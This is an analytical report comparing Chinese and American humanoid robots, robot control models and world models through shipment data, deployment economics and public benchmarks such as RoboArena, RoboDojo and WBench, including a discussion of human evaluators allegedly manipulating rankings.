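Reports also differ on China's share of the market. TechNode reported IDC's figure for China as 77.9%, whereas *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gave 95% for the same data. Most likely, Chinese companies made 95% of the robots and customers in China received 77.9%. Interact Analysis found a similar pattern in 2025, when Chinese makers had over 90% of production and about 75% of humanoids went to customers in China. The rest of China's output went abroad, mainly for academic research and entertainment.

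By every count, shipments of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 were roughly four to five times those of a year earlier. Worldwide shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter and 38,000 for the first nine months, according to Counterpoint data in Eastmoney's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Pass 16,000 in Third Quarter* (2026). In April, TrendForce's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese output would nearly double over the year, but by the ministry's figures it had already doubled by the end of June.

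Factory capacity is a less reliable sign of growth. *Embodied AI makes quantum leap in China* (Cheng, 2026) reported that the robot maker Leju and a partner have opened a production line that can build tens of thousands of humanoids a year, but Counterpoint found that Leju shipped 650 in the first half of 2026.

### What humanoids do at work

More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in that half-year went into entertainment, data production and research, according to Counterpoint. Service jobs, such as guiding visitors or working in shops, accounted for 19%, manufacturing for 13%, and warehousing and logistics for 5%. About 4,000 of the roughly 22,000 robots therefore went to factories and warehouses worldwide. China alone installed about 45 times that many industrial robots in an average six months of 2025.

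TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports a very different split from Smart Analytics Global, with over 70% in "industrial and commercial" applications. The two splits can both be right if "commercial" covers much of what Counterpoint calls entertainment. For example, Counterpoint notes that one of AgiBot's smaller models is popular with companies that rent out robots for performances, which is also a commercial use. The 70% figure is therefore not the share of robots working on production lines.

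The share of humanoids doing ordinary work seems to be growing. Wang estimates that only about 10% of those produced in 2025 went into real-world applications, mostly in small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investors or ties between suppliers and customers. Counterpoint's 18% for factories and warehouses suggests some progress since then, though the two firms sort robots differently. In the third quarter of 2026, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

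The robots' factory jobs are simple. UBTech has tested its Walker robots in electric car factories, where they inspect parts, sort materials and do basic assembly. Kepler's K2 carries loads of up to 30 kilograms. At the Wuxi washing machine plant of Midea, a household appliance maker, a six-armed machine helps with assembly. AgiBot has groups of robots on production lines at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer and the car parts maker Joyson. In March 2026, Galbot announced a successful test at the battery maker CATL. MERICS found that Chinese humanoids still struggle with tasks that need fine hand-eye coordination, such as assembling cables or inserting small parts.

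Customers evidently want more humanoid robots, since UBTech has raised its 2026 shipment target for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. But Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi, which develops robots and has factories that could use them, sees high hardware costs, unstable processes and a shortage of suitable factory jobs as obstacles to large-scale use, according to *Toward a smart economy* (Ma, 2026). Suitable jobs are scarce because cheaper industrial robots can often do the tasks that are regular enough for today's humanoids.

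There is little evidence on how fast the robots work. The best-known figure is still the UBTech founder's estimate that a robot is half as efficient as a person. Counterpoint's August 2026 release lists the newer deployments but gives no output per hour for any of them. The June campaign requires tests at each site, which would fill this gap if the ministry published the results.

Robots of other shapes can easily outperform human workers. Robot++, a company in Zhejiang, makes machines that cling to steel storage tanks with magnets, grind the welds and inspect them for faults. One of its engineers told Tao and Zhang that the robots finish a large tank in four days, while people need 15 days to a month and have to put up scaffolding first. These figures come from the seller, but the advantage is easy to believe because the machine's shape suits the job.

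The degree of human control is even harder to establish than speed. MERICS warns that humanoids in promotional videos seldom act autonomously and mostly follow a program or a remote operator. Wang expects workplace robots to remain semi-autonomous in the near term, with fixed rules or teleoperation for some tasks. He calls autonomy, a return on investment and the ability to do several tasks an "impossible triangle". A developer can get close to the first two by training a robot for a single job, such as plugging in battery connectors. A remote operator can make the same robot far more versatile, but the customer then pays for both a robot and a person.

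### What races and dances test

A robot's dance often starts as a recording of a person. Engineers adapt the dancer's movements to the robot's joints and limb lengths, then train a controller in simulation to follow them. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as reinforcement learning over thousands of simulated hours. Developers vary the simulated conditions so that the controller can cope when the real floor and robot differ slightly from the simulated ones. The finished controller typically has fewer than 10 million parameters, whereas vision and language models can have billions.

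A good performance is evidence of balance, strong motors and precise control, but the routine doesn't test whether the robot can recognise an unfamiliar object, pick it up or work out what to do next.

Over 100 teams entered the Beijing humanoid half marathon in April 2026, according to IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). The race tested whether their robots could keep their balance on slopes and sharp turns, keep their motors cool, and make their batteries last or swap them quickly. Only 38% of the teams used fully autonomous navigation, but the winning team, from Honor, did. A boxing tournament in Shenzhen that July may have been a better test of software, because all 32 teams used the same model of robot. Liu argues that the fights also tested how reliable the joints were under repeated impact, which also matters in factories.

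Liang Liang, of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, told Cheng that the marathon pushes companies to solve practical problems. This is true for hardware, since a robot whose joints overheat after 20 minutes is no use on a production line. But the winner ran for less than an hour, about an eighth of a normal shift, and didn't have to handle anything, so IDC goes too far when it calls the race a key benchmark of the industry's maturity. Frey and colleagues point out that even walking still needs work. Robots can now cross rough ground, but they don't understand what they are stepping on and lack the dexterity to place their feet carefully.

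### When a humanoid pays for itself

The highest price at which a robot earns back its cost in time is

P = T × (s × n × W − C)

where T is the payback period in years, s is the robot's speed relative to a person's, n is the number of shifts it works each day, W is the annual cost of one worker, and C is the annual cost of running the robot. Guotai Securities' break-even price of 160,000 yuan is the simplest case, with T = 2, W = 80,000, one shift at human speed and no running costs. The table adds a slower robot and a second shift, and gives the payback time at both ends of the price range from MERICS.

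| Robot | Saves per year (yuan) | Pays in two years at (yuan) | Payback at 300,000 yuan | Payback at 500,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, one shift | 80,000 | 160,000 | 3.8 years | 6.3 years |
| Half speed, one shift | 40,000 | 80,000 | 7.5 years | 12.5 years |
| Half speed, two shifts | 80,000 | 160,000 | 3.8 years | 6.3 years |
| Human speed, two shifts | 160,000 | 320,000 | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |

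Even at the lowest price, the robot has to work two shifts at close to human speed to pay for itself in two years.

Supervision greatly reduces the saving. If a technician on the same 80,000 yuan looks after four robots that work at half speed, each robot adds 20,000 yuan in technician's wages per shift. That halves the saving from each robot and lowers the break-even price for one shift to 40,000 yuan. If the technician can manage only two robots, there is no saving, even if the robots are free. This is why reliability matters more than price, and why Wang expects teleoperated humanoids to succeed first in dangerous jobs or where the operator can live in a country with much lower wages.

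Some humanoids are cheaper. IDC put the industry's 2025 revenue at about $440 million, which works out to roughly $24,000 (about 170,000 yuan) per robot shipped. Unitree's G1 costs around €11,650, which is less than 100,000 yuan and well below Guotai's threshold. But Counterpoint reports that the G1 sells mainly for research and education, and a low price helps a factory only if the robot can do the factory's work.

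The price an employer can justify also depends on where the robot works. Replacing an American worker who costs $50,000 a year would justify a price of $100,000, or about 680,000 yuan, for a robot that works at human speed. A robot that works at half that speed would justify 340,000 yuan, which is still enough to buy the cheapest Chinese industrial humanoids before shipping and tariffs. Low wages and a dense network of suppliers help China build humanoids, but low wages also give employers there less reason to use them.

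### Humanoids in the United States

American makers produce far fewer humanoids than Chinese ones. AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 in 2025, while Tesla and Figure AI, a Californian start-up, each shipped a few hundred at most, according to data from the research firm Omdia cited by Fortune (2026). GDN Online reported that AgiBot's and Unitree's volumes were again far larger than those of Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics in the first half of 2026. If Chinese makers shipped 97% of the 19,100 humanoids that Smart Analytics Global counted, makers in all other countries shipped fewer than 600. On IDC's figures, they shipped about 1,250.

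China's lead in humanoid numbers is probably smaller in factories and warehouses, because most Chinese humanoids work elsewhere. Counterpoint's percentages imply that about 4,000 humanoids went to such workplaces. Even if these included every humanoid made outside China, Chinese robots there would outnumber the rest by between two and six to one, compared with about twenty or thirty to one for all shipments. Shipment counts can also miss robots that a company builds for itself, such as the Optimus robots Tesla plans to use in its own factories.

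Some American companies have published how much work their robots did. Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had spent more than 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 metal parts for welding, or about one every 50 seconds. In the same month, Agility said that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 storage boxes at a warehouse in Georgia. These are the companies' own figures and, as in the Chinese trials, each describes a single repeated task. But the number of parts loaded is a better measure of usefulness than the number of robots delivered. At Tesla, Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that the company's factories were not yet using its Optimus robot in any material way.

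China has an overwhelming lead in producing humanoid robots and a smaller lead in the number at work. These leads do not necessarily extend to embodied AI as a whole, which also includes driverless taxis and warehouse robots. American companies run large fleets of both.

### From robots at work to better models

The strongest reason to count robots is that a large fleet may produce better AI. Liu sees China's many industrial settings and accumulating data as an advantage that other countries can't easily copy. Morgan Stanley's analysts treat the matter as unsettled. According to JRJ's *China's Annual Humanoid Output May Exceed 100,000* (2026), they think the industry's main question has shifted from whether companies can build humanoids to whether the robots can keep doing real tasks, and whether deployment will lead to more data, better models and lower costs.

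The amount of data robots collect is unlikely by itself to decide which country leads. LingBot-VLA, the control model that improved steadily with more data, used 20,000 hours of recordings. Ten robots working eight hours a day for 250 days could record that much, and the 4,000 humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in early 2026 could do it in a day. An American company with 300 robots could collect 30 times that amount in a year. If neither side is short of recordings, having ten times as many robots is a much smaller advantage.

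Most of those hours don't seem to become training data. IDC wrote in April 2026 that China had accumulated "tens of thousands of hours" of training data, which a few dozen robots could record in a year. Companies may privately hold much more. But Chinese makers had built well over 10,000 humanoids by then, so putting robots to work had not produced nearly as much data as that many robots could record.

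A robot at work produces useful training data only if it records its movements together with what it senses, and if the customer shares the recordings with the developer, which Chinese factories have often refused to do. The work must also contain something worth learning. A robot that performs the same dance every evening adds almost nothing, and developers improve walking mostly in simulation. Recordings from one robot may be of little use for another, because the industry, MERICS notes, has hardly standardised its hardware or software. Teleoperation is a drawback for the customer but useful for training, because each remotely controlled movement is a human demonstration of how to do the job.

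Shops may meet these conditions better than many factories. Galbot works with the delivery company Meituan on automated pharmacies, where a robot must pick packages of many shapes and sizes in an order that changes with every customer. A failed grasp is easy to detect, so the developer knows which recordings show mistakes. Counterpoint describes unstaffed pharmacies and similar shops as vital places for collecting training data. The third-quarter growth in "parks, shops and public places" includes both such jobs and performances, so it is hard to say how much useful data it will bring.

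China's best advantage may be its willingness to pay for early deployment. Few private companies have a commercial reason to keep a humanoid that works at half human speed on the line for the year or two it might take to improve. State firms with quotas, and cities that fund training centres, can keep one anyway. If the data from these sites is good, Chinese developers will get experience that the market would not have paid for. This support will have worked if robots need less human help as the fleet grows and a model trained at one site works better at the next, neither of which shipment figures measure.

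## Tests of robot control models on real robots

Most success rates for robot control models come from the companies that built them, and each company chooses its own robot, room and tasks. If one reports 90% for folding towels and another 70% for clearing tables, a buyer can't tell which model is better. Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, a profile of a start-up that develops robot tests, concludes that "no one actually knows how good anyone else is". The start-up has an interest in that conclusion. Several academic groups now run public tests, but robot companies can choose not to take part.

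Running a rival's model is also difficult, because a control model trained for one arm usually needs retraining before it can drive another with different joints and cameras. Results vary even with one robot and one model. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that the success rate on a task could swing from 0% to 100% with the same objects, depending largely on who set them out. A model's own developers moved the objects between runs, seemingly at random, until they found a "sweet spot" where the robot was more likely to succeed. People new to the task got unstable results because they sometimes hit the sweet spot by accident.

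### How RoboArena compares models

The best-known public ranking, *RoboArena*, uses the same type of robot throughout but lets almost everything else vary. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a network of seven universities in the United States, Canada and South Korea, working with Nvidia. Each site has a single Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper on a movable table.

An evaluator at one of the sites asks a central server for two models, and the server picks them at random without revealing their names. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction and runs one model until it finishes or time runs out. Then the evaluator puts the objects back as they were and runs the other model. The models stay on their owners' computers, so a company can enter without handing over its model.

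The evaluator gives each of the two models a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice. Evaluators set their own criteria. They often gave both models the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because it moved faster.

To turn these choices into a ranking, the simplest method gives each model an ability θ and assumes that

P(model 1 beats model 2) = σ(θ₁ − θ₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

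This is the Bradley-Terry model. A computer finds the abilities that make the recorded choices most likely. The method treats all comparisons as equally informative, though two models that both succeed at a very easy task reveal little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore also developed a version that sorts tasks into groups:

P(model 1 beats model 2) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ₁ + ψ₁ₜ − τₜ) · [1 − σ(θ₂ + ψ₂ₜ − τₜ)]

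Here νₜ is the share of comparisons in group t, τₜ is the group's difficulty, and ψ₁ₜ and ψ₂ₜ adjust for each model being unusually good or bad at that kind of task. The product is roughly the chance that model 1 succeeds and model 2 fails. If their chances of success are 60% and 40%, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. On an easy task, where the chances are 95% and 90%, it is only 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095.

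The researchers checked the method with seven models and 612 pairwise comparisons. After each comparison, the evaluators ran the other five models on the same task, which made 4,284 runs in all and gave a full ranking of the models. The pairwise rankings were closer to this full ranking than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the full ranking used RoboArena's own tasks. A hundred comparisons may be far too few when there are more models or their abilities are close.

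### Spirit AI passes Nvidia

On 3 June 2026 Spirit AI, a start-up in Hangzhou, announced that its model Spirit v1.6 had become the first from China to top RoboArena. The model scored 1,924, according to *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026). Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, part of a family launched two days earlier, scored 1,881, and an older Nvidia model, DreamZero, scored 1,763. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports that Spirit also announced a 1.5 billion yuan financing round on 3 June.

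RoboArena's scores are Elo scores, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of d points means

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Spirit led Cosmos3 by 43 points, which gives odds of 10^(43/400), or about 1.28 to 1, so evaluators should prefer Spirit in about 56 of 100 comparisons. The 161-point lead over DreamZero implies about 72 of 100.

Neither Feng nor The Next Web gives the number of comparisons or a margin of error, and both matter when the gap is this small. Two equally good models could easily split 100 direct comparisons 56 to 44 by chance, and it would take about 250 to tell a true 56% win rate from 50%. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay by a roboticist who had run a robot benchmark at Meta, describes Spirit as "vying for top spot but with low confidence". By then RoboArena had begun to mark models with few comparisons. On that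 evidence, Spirit and Nvidia were level.

RoboArena's ranking may also have been manipulated. Atreya and colleagues had warned in 2025 that they hadn't tested the benchmark against evaluators who tried to distort the results. In mid-June 2026, Pertsch, one of its maintainers, wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had seen some evidence of manipulation over the previous weeks and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. He named no team. Teams have a reason to volunteer as evaluators, because each comparison they run earns them one for their own model. According to the roboticist's essay, some teams had volunteered but often left assigned comparisons unfinished.

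Unfinished comparisons can bias a ranking if evaluators abandon the ones that a favoured model is losing. If a model would win 50 of 100 comparisons, but evaluators abandon a third of the 50 it would lose, it appears to win 60% of the time. That raises its rating by about 70 points, more than the gap between Spirit and Nvidia.

The original study also left out Google's own robot model, Gemini Robotics, and Helix, which Figure AI makes for its humanoids. All seven models in the study were built on PaliGemma, an open model from Google, or on π0, an open model from the Californian company Physical Intelligence. Neither Gemini Robotics nor Helix was in June's top three. Spirit's result is therefore evidence that its model outperforms Nvidia's models, but not that it outperforms Google's or Figure's.

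The robot in RoboArena is a single arm on a table, and most of its tasks involve picking things up and putting them down. The test is narrower than some reports suggest. The Next Web, for example, lists navigation among the skills that RoboArena measures.

### Tests with fixed tasks

A RoboArena score shows which of two models people prefer, but not how often either succeeds. RoboChallenge, which the Chinese company Dexmal runs with the American firm Hugging Face, measures success directly. It has ten robots of four types and 30 tasks on or around a table. Entrants train their models on demonstrations that the organisers supply, then use them to control the robots over the internet. To avoid the sweet-spot problem, the tester moves the objects until the live camera picture matches a stored photograph laid over it on the screen.

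American open models came first and second in the initial results of October 2025. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 42.67% of attempts and π0 in 28.33%, after Dexmal's staff had trained both for the test. College volunteers trained another version of π0.5, labelled a generalist, which succeeded in 17.67%. The gap between the two versions of π0.5 was larger than the gap between the staff-trained π0.5 and its predecessor, π0, so a score on such a test partly measures the skill of the team that entered the model.

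Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check which model an entrant is running. In theory a person could be controlling the robot. They rely on entrants' honesty and encourage them to release their models.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter rules. Its developers come mainly from universities in Hong Kong, mainland China and the United States, and a non-profit foundation maintains the ranking without commercial funding. The physical part has 18 tasks, six for each of three two-armed robots. Each model makes ten attempts at every task, and three people score the recordings without knowing which model they are watching. To get a verified place in the ranking, a team must release its model and code, and the model must pass a check with hidden arrangements of objects. The 180 attempts give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for a model that succeeds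 half the time.

These rules make cheating much harder, but they also exclude a company's best model if the company keeps it secret. RoboDojo reports results for such models separately. Physical Intelligence can enter its open models in a verified ranking, but Google can't enter Gemini Robotics unless it releases the model. If a Chinese model ranks first on such a test, that may partly reflect Chinese developers' greater willingness to release their models.

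Chinese companies have done well on RoboDojo. ROBOTERA (2026), a Beijing company also known as Robot Era, announced in October that its world-action model VPP2 had ranked first, without additional data. RoboDojo also ranks models on 42 simulated tasks, so VPP2's first place may not have been on physical robots. Later that month, Leiphone's *Manifold AI Tops RoboDojo-Agent* (2026) reported that a system from the Chinese start-up Manifold AI had scored 46.58 on a version of the test for AI agents, compared with 28.97 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

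### Language models take the top places

That comparison with OpenAI was out of date within a month. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several robot benchmarks in one index. A model with a 400-point lead over another has ten-to-one odds of outscoring it on the same benchmark. On 23 November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with 2,051 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked second. GPT-6.2 Astra led GPT-6 Astra by 317 points, which gives it odds of about six to one. Nine of the top ten models had come out in the previous three months.

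Both leaders are general-purpose language models that control a robot by writing code. They do much better than their coding skill would predict, so Playground believes that AI companies have begun to train them specifically for robots. The Chinese language model Kimi K3.1 Pro does not do much better than its coding skill would predict.

A language model's performance also depends on the software between it and the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. Wallstreetcn's *Upset at RoboColiseum* (2026) reports that in October four American language models lost to a dedicated robot model called Paimon at jobs such as opening doors and pouring, though the language models were better at following instructions and judging space. One recognised a cooking pot but gripped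 it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles. This test took place in simulation, which is usually easier for robots than a real kitchen.

Chinese developers are using the same approach. In early December 2026, agents built on language models held the top two places in RoboLab, a simulated test. Nvidia says RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. AMP1 succeeded in 86.0% of attempts, and SenseNova-RoboRSI, which shares a brand name with the Chinese company SenseTime's models, in 57.1%. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy succeeded in 36.8% and π0.5 in 28.0%.

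The leading models are still slow and unreliable on physical robots. Playground reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a real-robot test. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. A Chinese factory worker on 80,000 yuan a year costs less than $50 a day. Playground calculates that if progress continued at the pace since September, the best model would complete nine in ten of these tasks within a year, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. The faster forecast is based on only three months of progress, but a language model that improves at that pace could quickly make the robot rankings of mid-2026 irrelevant.

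### Who builds on whose models

Many of these systems are hard to assign to one country. Dexmal used American models to launch a Chinese test, and Chinese developers can train π0.5 further for their own robots because Physical Intelligence has published it. An open model gives a new company a starting point that would otherwise require tens of thousands of hours of robot data. If American companies stopped publishing their models, Chinese developers could still use the versions they already have but would not get the next one.

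American developers also rely on Chinese work. Nvidia built DreamZero on Wan, an open video model from Alibaba. Spirit has published its control model, so American laboratories can study and adapt it. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, reportedly said in 2025 that many US companies used Chinese data to train robot models, though The Next Web notes that nobody has fully verified this. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well leading language models could control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid.

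A ranking of finished models doesn't show which ones were built on other developers' models. If a Chinese company improves an American open model and then ranks above it, the result shows that the company is skilled at training and adapting models, but not that it could have built the original.

### Is American research still ahead?

In April 2026 MERICS judged that China still looked to American research for breakthroughs in robot intelligence, such as the vision-language-action (VLA) model, which Google DeepMind first developed. It thought Chinese teams were making progress in particular areas but lacked general models. Galbot, for example, had separate models for grasping, navigation and shop work.

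Spirit v1.6 made the judgement about general models out of date within two months. It performed about as well as Nvidia's best entry on tasks that evaluators made up on the spot. The wider judgement has held up better. Reuters interviewed analysts and executives at five Chinese robotics firms and concluded that American companies led in some advanced robot AI systems, in an article The Business Times published as *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026). Gao Yang, a co-founder of Spirit, called the brain "the weakest link in the complete robotics stack". Executives raising money to build robot brains have some reason to stress the weakness, but little reason to exaggerate an American lead.

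Neither country has a clear lead in capability among dedicated robot models whose makers enter public tests. The United States is ahead in Playground's results for general-purpose models that can also control robots. Nobody has published a comparison that includes the best closed robot models from both countries.

Some Chinese experts think the whole field is at an early stage. Zhang Jianzhong, who runs the processor maker Moore Threads, told the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 that embodied AI models are "at least five years behind" language models, according to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026). He pointed out that most VLAs have around seven billion parameters, while earlier language models had already reached a hundred billion, and that many teams train VLAs on a few dozen processors or fewer. He considered the shortage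 of physical data an even greater problem. He also predicted that the next breakthroughs will need thousands or tens of thousands of processors, and his company would benefit from that demand.

Other speakers gave different reasons for slow progress. Xie Shaofeng, who heads the national committee on humanoid robot standards, said that companies keep solving the same problems because they use different sensors, movements and data formats. Gordon Cheng of the Technical University of Munich questioned whether robots need so much data. His team trains them to work out the purpose of a person's actions, such as sorting oranges, instead of copying each movement. Estimates at the conference for when large-scale deployment would happen ranged from three to eight years away, depending on the job.

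When Zhang compared model sizes, he assumed robots would keep using their own small models. Three months later, the two highest-rated robot controllers were language models, which already have the size and general knowledge he said robot models lacked. His point about physical data is stronger, because the same language models still fail nine in ten of the hardest tasks on real robots.

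## Tests of world models

Testers can score a robot control model by counting the tasks its robot completes. But a world model produces a prediction, usually a video, which can be good in several ways. It may look real, stay consistent, obey physics, show the result of the exact action a robot proposes, or help the robot complete its task. A video with one of these qualities often lacks others, so a country could lead on one and trail on another.

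### Who builds world models

Companies build world models for different customers. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates worlds for people to explore, and its Veo models make videos. Nvidia designed Cosmos for developers of robots and self-driving cars. Meta's V-JEPA 2 plans the movements of a robot arm, and its smaller NWM model predicts what a robot will see as it moves through a building. World Labs sells Marble, which turns text and pictures into 3D scenes. According to MERICS, Yann LeCun, previously Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs in Paris to pursue his own approach to learning.

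China's big internet companies mostly work on video and explorable worlds, while SenseTime, GigaAI and Robot Era concentrate on robots. MERICS also lists Huawei and the carmaker XPeng among prominent Chinese developers. Both sell driving systems, but neither has a model in the public rankings described below.

| Developer | Model | Main use | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Genie 3 | Explorable worlds | Closed |
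| Nvidia | Cosmos 3 | Video, robot training data, robot control | Open |
| Meta | V-JEPA 2 | Planning robot movements | Open |
| World Labs | Marble | 3D scenes | Closed |
| Alibaba | Wan 2.2 | Video | Open |
| Alibaba | Happy Oyster | Explorable worlds | Closed |
| Ant Group | LingBot-World | Explorable worlds | Open |
| Tencent | HY-World 1.5 | Explorable worlds | Open |
| SenseTime | Kairos 3.0 | Robots | Open |
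| GigaAI | GigaWorld-1 | Testing robot control models | Open |
| Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center | WoW | Robot training data | Open |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Emu3.5 | Text, images and predicted scenes | Open |

Robot Era's founder, Chen Jianyu, thinks robots should learn from video because it contains far more information about physical interactions than language does. *Robot Era founder backs world models as embodied AI race heats up* (Liu Caiyi, 2026) reports that Robot Era collects training data from robots already working in logistics, so it doesn't have to rely solely on dedicated training sites.

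State support is clearest for the last two developers in the table. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit institute that China's science ministry and Beijing's city government helped set up in 2018. The humanoid centre has had national status since 2024. State support for the private companies' world models is much harder to document, because the publicly known state investments are mostly in robot makers.

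### What the tests measure

*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, divides the tests into two groups. Open-loop tests evaluate the model's predictions, usually as video. Closed-loop tests use the model in a real or simulated robot system and measure how often the robot succeeds.

Visual quality is the easiest thing to measure. A program trained on people's ratings of pictures can score each frame, or people can watch two videos and choose the better one. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used both methods, with 70 people judging 3,500 videos.

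Consistency over time takes longer videos. Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*, let each model run for up to a minute, average its picture quality over three-second stretches, and calculate the drift

D = (s_best − s_worst) / s_best

where s_best and s_worst are the scores of the best and worst stretches. A video that scores 0.60 at its best and 0.45 at its worst has a drift of 25%. Comparing only the start and the end would miss a video that collapses in the middle and then partly recovers, which Xu and colleagues saw often.

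They also test memory. The user leaves a place and comes back, and a program reconstructs the place in 3D, once from the video before the user leaves and once from the video after the user returns. One score, r, measures how much of the original geometry is still there, and another, a, measures how much of the later geometry matches something the video had already shown. The combined score is 2ra / (r + a), which is low if either part is low. A model that keeps nearly all the old buildings (r = 0.9) but adds many new ones (a = 0.3) scores 0.45.

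Tests of physical law check for errors such as a person walking through a wall, and the judge is often another AI model. Shang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both use versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, so a blind spot in that model would affect both tests. For *WorldPhy* (2026), a newer test for robotics, human annotators scored videos from Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano and two Chinese models, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0.

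To measure how well a model responds to actions, Xu and colleagues estimate from the video how the camera moved and work out which keys would have produced that movement. If the user pressed "forward" and the video also veers to the right, the model gets credit for a partial match but not an exact one. Shang and colleagues compare the path of a robot's arm in the generated video with its path in a recording of the same task.

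Usefulness is the quality that takes the most work to test, because testers have to build the rest of the robot system around the model, whether the model is used to plan movements, generate training data or replace a simulator.

### Chinese models lead in explorable worlds

*WBench* (2026) covers all of these qualities except usefulness to a robot. It has 289 cases with 1,058 interactions, in which a user moves around, directs a character, changes an event or switches the viewpoint. A model's overall score is the average of five scores out of 100, for video quality, faithfulness to the described setting, interaction, consistency and physics. The table gives selected results from the leaderboard that Meituan LongCat, the AI team of the delivery company Meituan, published in May 2026. The leaderboard's interaction scores cover only navigation.

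| Rank | Model | Developer | Overall | Navigation | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kling 3.0 | Kuaishou | 79.2 | 70.3 | 69.3 |
| 2 | LingBot-World | Ant Group | 78.8 | 79.8 | 71.2 |
| 3 | Wan 2.7 | Alibaba | 78.5 | 66.0 | 71.8 |
| 4 | HY-World 1.5 | Tencent | 78.4 | 87.5 | 66.3 |
| 5 | HY-Video 1.5 | Tencent | 78.2 | 71.8 | 67.4 |
| 6 | Happy Oyster | Alibaba | 77.1 | 85.1 | 63.5 |
| 7 | Seedance 1.5 | ByteDance | 76.5 | 68.0 | 68.4 |
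| 8 | Cosmos 2.5 | Nvidia | 75.2 | 64.1 | 67.4 |
| 12 | Genie 3 | Google | 74.1 | 73.3 | 65.7 |
| 17 | Kairos 3.0 | SenseTime | 70.7 | 65.1 | 60.4 |

Chinese models fill the first seven places, but they make up 17 of the 20 entrants. If the order were random, they would take the first seven places about a quarter of the time. The United States has only two entrants, and Nvidia released the newer Cosmos 3 too late to be included. The top five scores are within a point of each other. Meituan's own model came 13th, so there is no obvious sign that the company favoured itself.

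The navigation scores are stronger evidence of a Chinese advantage. Tencent's and Alibaba's models for exploring worlds beat Google's Genie 3, which has the same purpose, by 12 to 14 points. All such models still have trouble with long sequences, and navigation accuracy fell by an average of 21 points between the first and fourth interactions.

The physics scores are harder to interpret. They correlate strongly with video quality (0.82) and hardly at all with how well a model follows instructions. Meituan LongCat suggests that correct physics comes from visual fidelity, but the judges may also find sharper videos more plausible.

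On another video test, WorldModelBench, the two countries' models are nearly level. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) gives the larger version of Alibaba's Wan 2.2 a score of 8.28 out of 10 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano 8.13 (±0.13). Training with the paper's method for learning physics raised Wan's score to 8.43 and Cosmos 3 Nano's to 8.83, a gain for Cosmos of more than four times the original gap, which put Nvidia's model ahead.

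### Good video can be a poor guide to action

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2025) tested whether world models help a simulated robot to act. In one task, the robot has to identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from a bad angle. It considers several ways to move, and the world model generates the view the robot would have after each. The robot uses these views to decide where to go and what the object is. Then it moves, captures the actual view and repeats the process.

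Without a world model, the robot identified the object in 50.3% of 551 trials. Among the 12 world models on an early *World-in-World* leaderboard, Nvidia's Cosmos, as released, had the best picture quality (0.480) but the lowest success rate (55.4%). After the researchers trained it further on recordings of movements and the views that followed, its picture quality fell to 0.360, but its success rate rose to 60.3%.

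The original Cosmos took its instructions as text. If a robot is considering a turn of 22.5 degrees and the model generates a flawless video of a 40-degree turn, the video shows the object from the wrong position. If it shows a handle on the far side, the robot may conclude that the object is a mug, or choose a path that doesn't reveal what it needs to see.

Cosmos succeeded in only about 27 more trials after further training, and that gain alone could be partly luck. But further training raised the success rate of every video model for which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report results on this task both with and without it. Alibaba's Wan 2.1, for example, rose from 58.3% to 62.6% while its picture quality fell.

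Neither country clearly leads on this test. Gen-4, a closed model from the New York company Runway, scored highest at identifying objects, with 64.8%. In a navigation task, a version of Wan 2.2 came first with 46.5%, compared with 41.7% for Cosmos and 35.4% without a world model. That version of Wan uses seven times as many parameters at each step as the version of Cosmos. A smaller version of Wan 2.2, still more than twice the size of Cosmos, did worse than Cosmos on both tasks.

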